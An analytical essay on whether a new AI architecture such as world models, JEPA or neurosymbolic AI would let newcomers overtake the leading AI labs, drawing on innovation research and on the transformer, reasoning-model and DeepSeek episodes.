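In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified major technical advances by their effect on existing skills. An advance is competence-enhancing if it builds on what firms already know, and competence-destroying if it requires new skills and knowledge. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) gives the electronic calculator as an example of the second kind. Makers of electromechanical calculators knew how to build complicated machinery and had people to service it. Electronic calculators needed no servicing, and ordinary office-equipment shops could sell them, so both advantages lost most of their value. For an AI lab, a better way to train transformers would be competence-enhancing, while a system that learned without backpropagation would probably be competence-destroying.

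Even a change that looks small can badly hurt a leading company. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes changes that leave a product's components much the same but link them in a new way. "Architecture" here means how the parts of any product fit together, which is broader than the design of a neural network. A portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, like a ceiling fan, but a company that has only made ceiling fans will have trouble designing a portable one. Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, and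 for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry settles on a dominant design, firms stop learning about the alternatives and organize themselves around its parts. An AI lab could have excellent teams for data, attention and reinforcement learning, but nobody whose job is to ask whether the parts should fit together differently. The transformer was largely an architectural innovation in this sense. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and Google's team removed the recurrent part and built the network around attention.

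A firm can also have the right design first and still lose. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* gives the example of the British company EMI, which invented the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead, and by the eighth it had left the business. It lost to General Electric, which already had a reputation for quality and service in hospital equipment. Teece calls such advantages complementary assets, meaning whatever an inventor needs besides the idea to profit from it. Some are generic, such as ordinary machine tools, which anyone can buy or rent. Others are specialized for a particular innovation and often take years to build.

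Rothaermel and Hill used 26 years of data to study incumbents in four industries where a technological change had made existing skills obsolete. As a group, the incumbents tended to do worse after the change if newcomers needed only generic assets, and better if newcomers needed specialized ones. Biotechnology start-ups, for example, often formed alliances with established drug companies, which took a share of the profits because they had the specialized assets.

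After a change in architecture, the leader stays in front if it can master the new design before the newcomer can acquire the assets the leader already has. General Electric learned to build scanners before EMI could match its position with hospitals. Leaders therefore lose their position when a change makes their assets worthless, leaving the newcomer little to acquire, or when they refuse to adopt the new design. Even a leader that wants to adopt it can take a long time, as Xerox did.

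Compute is the most important complementary asset for frontier labs. It is generic because the same chips can train almost any neural network and cloud companies rent them out. But a start-up can't rent a few hundred thousand of the newest chips at short notice, and building a data center takes a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic got around this by taking investment and computing power from Microsoft and Amazon, much as the biotechnology start-ups did with drug companies. A newcomer with a proven breakthrough could do the same, so the owners of data centers are in a safer position than any lab that rents from them.

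### The case that leaders would survive

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI is far away because language models can't become AGI. He argues that frontier labs have no reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, then continue scaling with whichever one succeeded. His argument implies that today's leaders would survive a change of paradigm, although he doesn't discuss who would lead.

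He also expects the leading labs to supply the compute quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but labs spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier lab "willing to bet on it" could soon give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. But compute would not be enough for a lab that, like RCA, saw little reason to switch or, like Xerox, struggled to master the new design.

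The best-funded proposals for a new architecture are world models, systems that learn how an environment changes so that they can predict what will happen next. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's versions to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The current leaders are pursuing the idea too. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta among the companies building world models.

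Leaders can also buy the skills they lack. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in anticancer drug discovery, argues that established firms' research performance depends both on how many of their old skills become obsolete and on their access to new ones. AI labs can get new skills unusually easily because researchers publish, change employers and sell their start-ups. In 2013 Google bought a three-person company formed by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, months after their neural network won the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous. Google bought DeepMind the following year.

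### When a successor might appear

Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *n* years will probably last about *n* more. The transformer is nine years old. On this rule, the chance that no equally important successor appears within *t* years is

P(no successor within *t* years) = 9/(9 + *t*)

Setting this to 75% gives *t* = 3, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within three years, rising to 50% within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago. Using 16 instead of nine in the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within a little over five years.

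The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance. The nine years so far are then equally likely to be any fraction of the whole period. The period lasts longer than 9 + *t* years only if that fraction is smaller than 9/(9 + *t*), which has probability 9/(9 + *t*).

This is weak evidence, because the formula's only information about AI is one date, which is open to dispute. Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes reasoning at run time, from 2024. Counting from then replaces nine years with two and gives a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. The rule would also have failed badly in the past. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given only a 2% chance of an equally important advance within a year, but Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010.

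Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule predicts, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems will increasingly help them. That is a better argument than the formula. A successor within a few years is quite plausible, but the 25% figure deserves little weight.

AI systems may also find the new design themselves, which would increase the advantage of whoever has the best models and the most compute. Searching for an architecture means generating many ideas and training many small models to test them. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A leading lab can give such agents far more chips than a start-up can, and can keep the resulting design secret. So far, though, most of the known improvements AI agents have made to AI systems have been to existing designs.

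### The case that leaders would fall

A design that needed far less compute would reduce the value of the leaders' main asset, their computing power. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, is a small example of how cheap an unusual design can be. It contains no neural network and solves the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, by searching for short programs that reproduce each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, about the same share as the best entries in a 2025 contest solved on the private set. AlexNot cost $0.000035 per puzzle, and those entries cost over 5,000 times as much.

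That score is too low to make existing data centers worthless. Case and Danger also scored much higher, 31.53%, by combining AlexNot with the neural network that had won the contest. They released the code for free and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs. A leading lab could add something similar to its own models now.

A more efficient design alone rarely changes who leads, because the leader can use it too. Suppose a start-up has a tenth of a leader's compute and discovers a design that is 20 times as efficient. Its model is then as good as one trained the old way with twice the leader's compute (20/10 = 2). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a factor of two is worth less than four months of progress (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 years). Once the leader copies the design, it again has ten times the start-up's effective compute. A more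 efficient design would change the ranking permanently only if extra compute stopped making models much better.

A design that needed different chips would be a greater threat, because it might run badly on every chip the leaders own. Investors are already funding new kinds of hardware, including Kindred Ventures, which has invested in Extropic, a company building specialized chips for world models, according to Fortune. But Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and the design's inventor would have to wait for it too. The leaders would lose their place only if the inventor ordered its chips long before the leaders noticed, or if the leaders couldn't get the same chips afterwards. They could still use their buildings and power connections, which are among the slowest parts of a data center to replace.

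Existing data centers could also make the leaders reluctant to change. Suppose a data center full of old chips costs $30 million a year in electricity and staff, and a new one that does the same work with better chips costs $40 million a year, including the price of the chips. A start-up has to buy chips anyway, so it chooses the new ones. A company that has already paid for the old chips saves $10 million a year by keeping them. That would be sensible if it wanted to serve chatbots cheaply, but a mistake in a race to superintelligence if the new chips also made better models possible. The largest companies could afford to run both.

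The inventor's best protection is secrecy. Teece notes that trade secrets work only if a firm can sell its product without revealing the technology, as makers of industrial processes often can. A lab that offers its model over the internet is in a similar position, because customers see only the output. Rivals could still learn the design by hiring the lab's researchers, but not by distilling the model, which means training their own on its output.

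Some start-ups building world models are very secretive. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even their partners and suppliers sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on. Michael Rabbat, a vice president of the start-up AMI Labs, would say only that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). These companies are mostly hiding their product plans, though. That may delay competitors in a new market, but AMI Labs' basic method has been public since 2022.

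### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. He thinks the leading labs are on the wrong path. In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

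One of his arguments is about data. As Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports from an interview, LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that each of the two million fibers in the optic nerves carries about one byte per second. This comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is roughly as much as all the text that developers use to pretrain a large language model. Reading that text would take a person about 400,000 years. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

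The calculation shows that there is a lot of data outside text, but not that intelligence requires it. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before, so 10¹⁴ bytes of vision contain much less information than 10¹⁴ bytes of text. Children who are blind from birth become intelligent adults. Leading labs now train their models on images and sound as well as text.

LeCun's more important argument is that an intelligent system has to plan by predicting the consequences of its actions before it acts, and he considers language models "completely incapable" of this. He also thinks they only produce one token after another without really searching for an answer, and that chain of thought is a very inefficient substitute for search.

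His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). If someone lets go of a pen balanced on a hand, an observer can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A model that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes its capacity on such details. LeCun says he spent ten years failing with models of this kind. JEPA uses an encoder *E*, a network that turns what the system sees into a vector, and a predictor *P*, which estimates the vector for what comes next. If *x* is the scene now, *a* an action and *y* the scene afterwards, training tries to reduce the error

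‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the direction of the fall. To plan, the system tries different actions inside its own model and picks the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Training has to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same vector, which would reduce the error to zero without the system learning anything.

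JEPA can be built with transformers. Meta's JEPA models for video, which LeCun worked on, use transformers as encoders and train on ordinary AI chips. They differ from earlier models mainly in their training goal. So if LeCun is right about JEPA, the leaders' data centers would remain useful.

His claims about planning look much weaker than they did a year ago. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. It is hard to see how a system that cannot search for an answer could have done so much of that work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*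 that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things any more.

LeCun can reply that he had already made an exception for mathematics and coding, where manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. That is a fair defense of his theory, but the exception matters a great deal for the race because AI research consists largely of mathematics, coding and experiments that run on computers. Language models could therefore speed up research, and perhaps discover their own successor, even if they never understand physical events such as a pen falling.

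LeCun's argument is still stronger for the physical world. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said in July 2026 that language models are essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data, and he blames this for the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. If world models turned out to be essential for robots, one company could lead in robotics while another led in research. A country that wanted to turn a lead in AI into military power would need both.

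### Marcus's case against language models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also expects AI to move beyond pure language models, but he favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or program code. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that large models have persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning and that scaling is not enough to fix this.

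Marcus was impressed by the Riemann proof but did not change his mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that the two relied on Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and on its library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Few other fields have anything comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

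He is right that checking is much easier in mathematics than in medicine or business. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write most of Anthropic's code. A mathematician can use Lean to check a proof, but somebody still has to find it.

Marcus also claims that part of the change he wanted has already happened. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he calls Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, plainly neurosymbolic and writes "The paradigm has changed." Many researchers would dispute that description, but if it is correct, a leading lab made the change, and Marcus expects its competitors to follow. His views on language models therefore give little reason to expect new leaders.

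In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus recalls warning in 2023 that OpenAI would not keep its lead because every lab was using similar techniques and data. He was right, as the labs have since traded first place repeatedly. If good ideas spread this easily, a start-up with a new architecture would also have trouble keeping its lead.

### What the new start-ups have achieved

Investors have put billions into alternatives to language models. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company, then less than three months old, was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment. World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, raised $1 billion in February, including $200 million from the design-software company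 Autodesk, according to Emergent's *World Models AI*. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports a €267 million round for Odyssey.

| Company | Money raised | Backers include | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion by August 2026 | Nvidia | No released model that is publicly known |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Nvidia, Samsung, Jeff Bezos's investment office | Research papers, no product |
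| World Labs | $1 billion in February 2026 | Autodesk | Marble, which turns text, images or video into 3D environments |
| Odyssey | €267 million in June 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, AMD | Models that simulate the physical world |

These sums are small for this race, though large for young companies. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop. AMI Labs has raised about a tenth of that, so even if it spent everything on one project, its design would have to be about ten times as efficient to compete at the same kind of work. It is aiming instead at factories, robots and healthcare, where it may not need to be that much more efficient.

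The scientific results are modest so far. In June 2026 AMI Labs had about a dozen employees, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Two papers from LeCun's circle had come out in late May. One gave a formal proof supporting JEPA's training goal, though the guarantee depends heavily on how developers train the system. The other introduced a benchmark on which existing world models proved brittle. AMI Labs expects its research program to take years, so modest early results don't count against it, but they pose little threat to the leading labs so far.

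Amazon and Nvidia already profit from language models, and they have also bought shares in companies building alternatives. If a world-model company succeeded, it might well overtake Anthropic or OpenAI without weakening Amazon or Nvidia. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures expects many kinds of models with different architectures, not one that beats all the others. He has an interest in saying so, because he has invested in several of them. If he is right, there would be no single ranking for a newcomer to top.

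Meta may have repeated RCA's mistake. It employed LeCun when he proposed JEPA in 2022, and it had far more compute than AMI Labs will have for years. Yet he left to pursue the idea elsewhere, telling Mark Zuckerberg of his decision in November 2025 (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Meta still works on world models, so it could catch up if the idea succeeds.

### The transformer, 2017 to 2022

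The history of AI since 2017 offers a few tests of the rule. Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. Google released its own transformer for understanding text, BERT, in October 2018 and began using it in its search engine in 2019.

But OpenAI was quicker to make transformers much larger and to offer one to the public. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 and held it back, partly because wrong answers might damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced its first model at GPT-4's level almost nine months later, in December 2023.

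OpenAI therefore overtook Google using a design that Google had invented. Google's AI chips, enormous amounts of data and billions of users remained valuable, but it was slow to use the design at full scale, which is a mild case of refusing to adopt it. OpenAI lacked the compute and got it from Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. The new architecture may not fully explain why OpenAI pulled ahead. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's early results with other kinds of network had already convinced it to bet on scale.

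Google also recovered. In October 2026, its Gemini 4 Argon matched one of Anthropic's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. EMI never recovered from a similar defeat, but Google had the money and chips to try again.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and kept its method secret. Google released an experimental reasoning model after 98 days, on December 19. DeepSeek released R1 after 130 days, on January 20, 2025, and published how it had trained the model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 165 days, on February 24.

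Secrecy therefore gave OpenAI three to five months before rivals had something similar, though some took longer to match its performance. The new method gave its inventor, already one of the leaders, a temporary advantage. Anthropic's progress sped up about as much in late 2025, and Anthropic later took the lead.

DeepSeek gained the most in reputation. R1 turned it from a lab little known outside China into the most famous open-weight developer in the world, though it did not overtake the closed labs. R1 changed the training method, not the architecture, so every lab's chips and most of its skills kept their value. The episode is therefore a good test of how fast leaders copy an idea that builds on their existing skills, but not of how they would cope with one that made those skills obsolete.

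### DeepSeek's low-cost training

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its cheaply trained model from December 2024. V3 used a mixture of experts, an older idea from Google. When R1 became popular in January 2025, many investors concluded that the leaders' huge data centers might be unnecessary. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion, about 17% of its market value.

The investors were wrong. If they had been right, compute would have become worthless and the leaders would have been in serious trouble. But labs used cheaper training to make better models, not to spend less, and the largest companies have since increased their spending enormously. Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

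The ranking of open-weight labs did change. Models from Chinese labs replaced Meta's Llama models as the best known. DeepSeek had published its design, so it could not keep the advantage to itself. Less than seven months after DeepSeek-V3 came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which closely followed its architecture. By December 2026, Moonshot, not DeepSeek, had the best open-weight model.

| Change | Inventor | Who gained most | Time rivals took to copy it | Did the ranking change? |
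|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI | 12 months for OpenAI's first GPT | Yes, OpenAI overtook Google |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | OpenAI at first, then DeepSeek | 98 days (Google), 130 (DeepSeek), 165 (Anthropic) | Not at the top until Anthropic's later advance |
| Low-cost training | DeepSeek, December 2024, from older ideas | DeepSeek, then other Chinese labs | Under seven months (Moonshot) | Only among open-weight labs |

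These episodes suggest that leaders keep their position through a change of architecture if they act on it. The one time the top company was overtaken, it was because it hesitated, and that is less likely to happen again while every large company is afraid of missing the next transformer. But there are only three cases, and all of them involved neural networks trained with backpropagation on similar chips, so they are weak evidence about a design that would need different hardware.

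### When a new design would reorder the field

A new architecture could affect competition between countries differently from competition between companies. Export controls limit Chinese labs' supply of advanced chips, so a design that needed much less compute, or that ran well on Chinese chips, would help China more than the United States. But if a Chinese lab published such a design, as DeepSeek did, American labs would adopt it and could run it on more chips. If an American lab found it and kept it secret, Chinese labs might take longer to catch up than they do now.

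| Condition | Probable effect on who leads | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The design builds on transformers and runs on existing chips | Little, because leaders adopt it within months | Reasoning models |
| It needs much less compute, but more compute still helps | The inventor gains a short lead, then leaders use it at larger scale | DeepSeek's low-cost training |
| It needs so little compute that more adds almost nothing | Large data centers lose their value and many labs can compete | Electronic calculators |
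| It needs chips that only the inventor has | The inventor could lead until the others get the chips, perhaps for two to three years | None in AI since 2017 |
| A leader has the design but hesitates to use it | A bolder rival overtakes it, though a rich leader can recover | Google and the transformer |
| A start-up finds it, keeps it secret and has a rich partner | The start-up could join or overtake the leaders, and its partner shares the gains | OpenAI and Microsoft, though without the secrecy |
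| A leading lab's own AI finds it and the lab keeps it secret | The existing leader moves further ahead | None yet |
| It is much better only at physical tasks | Different companies lead in robotics and in research | None yet |
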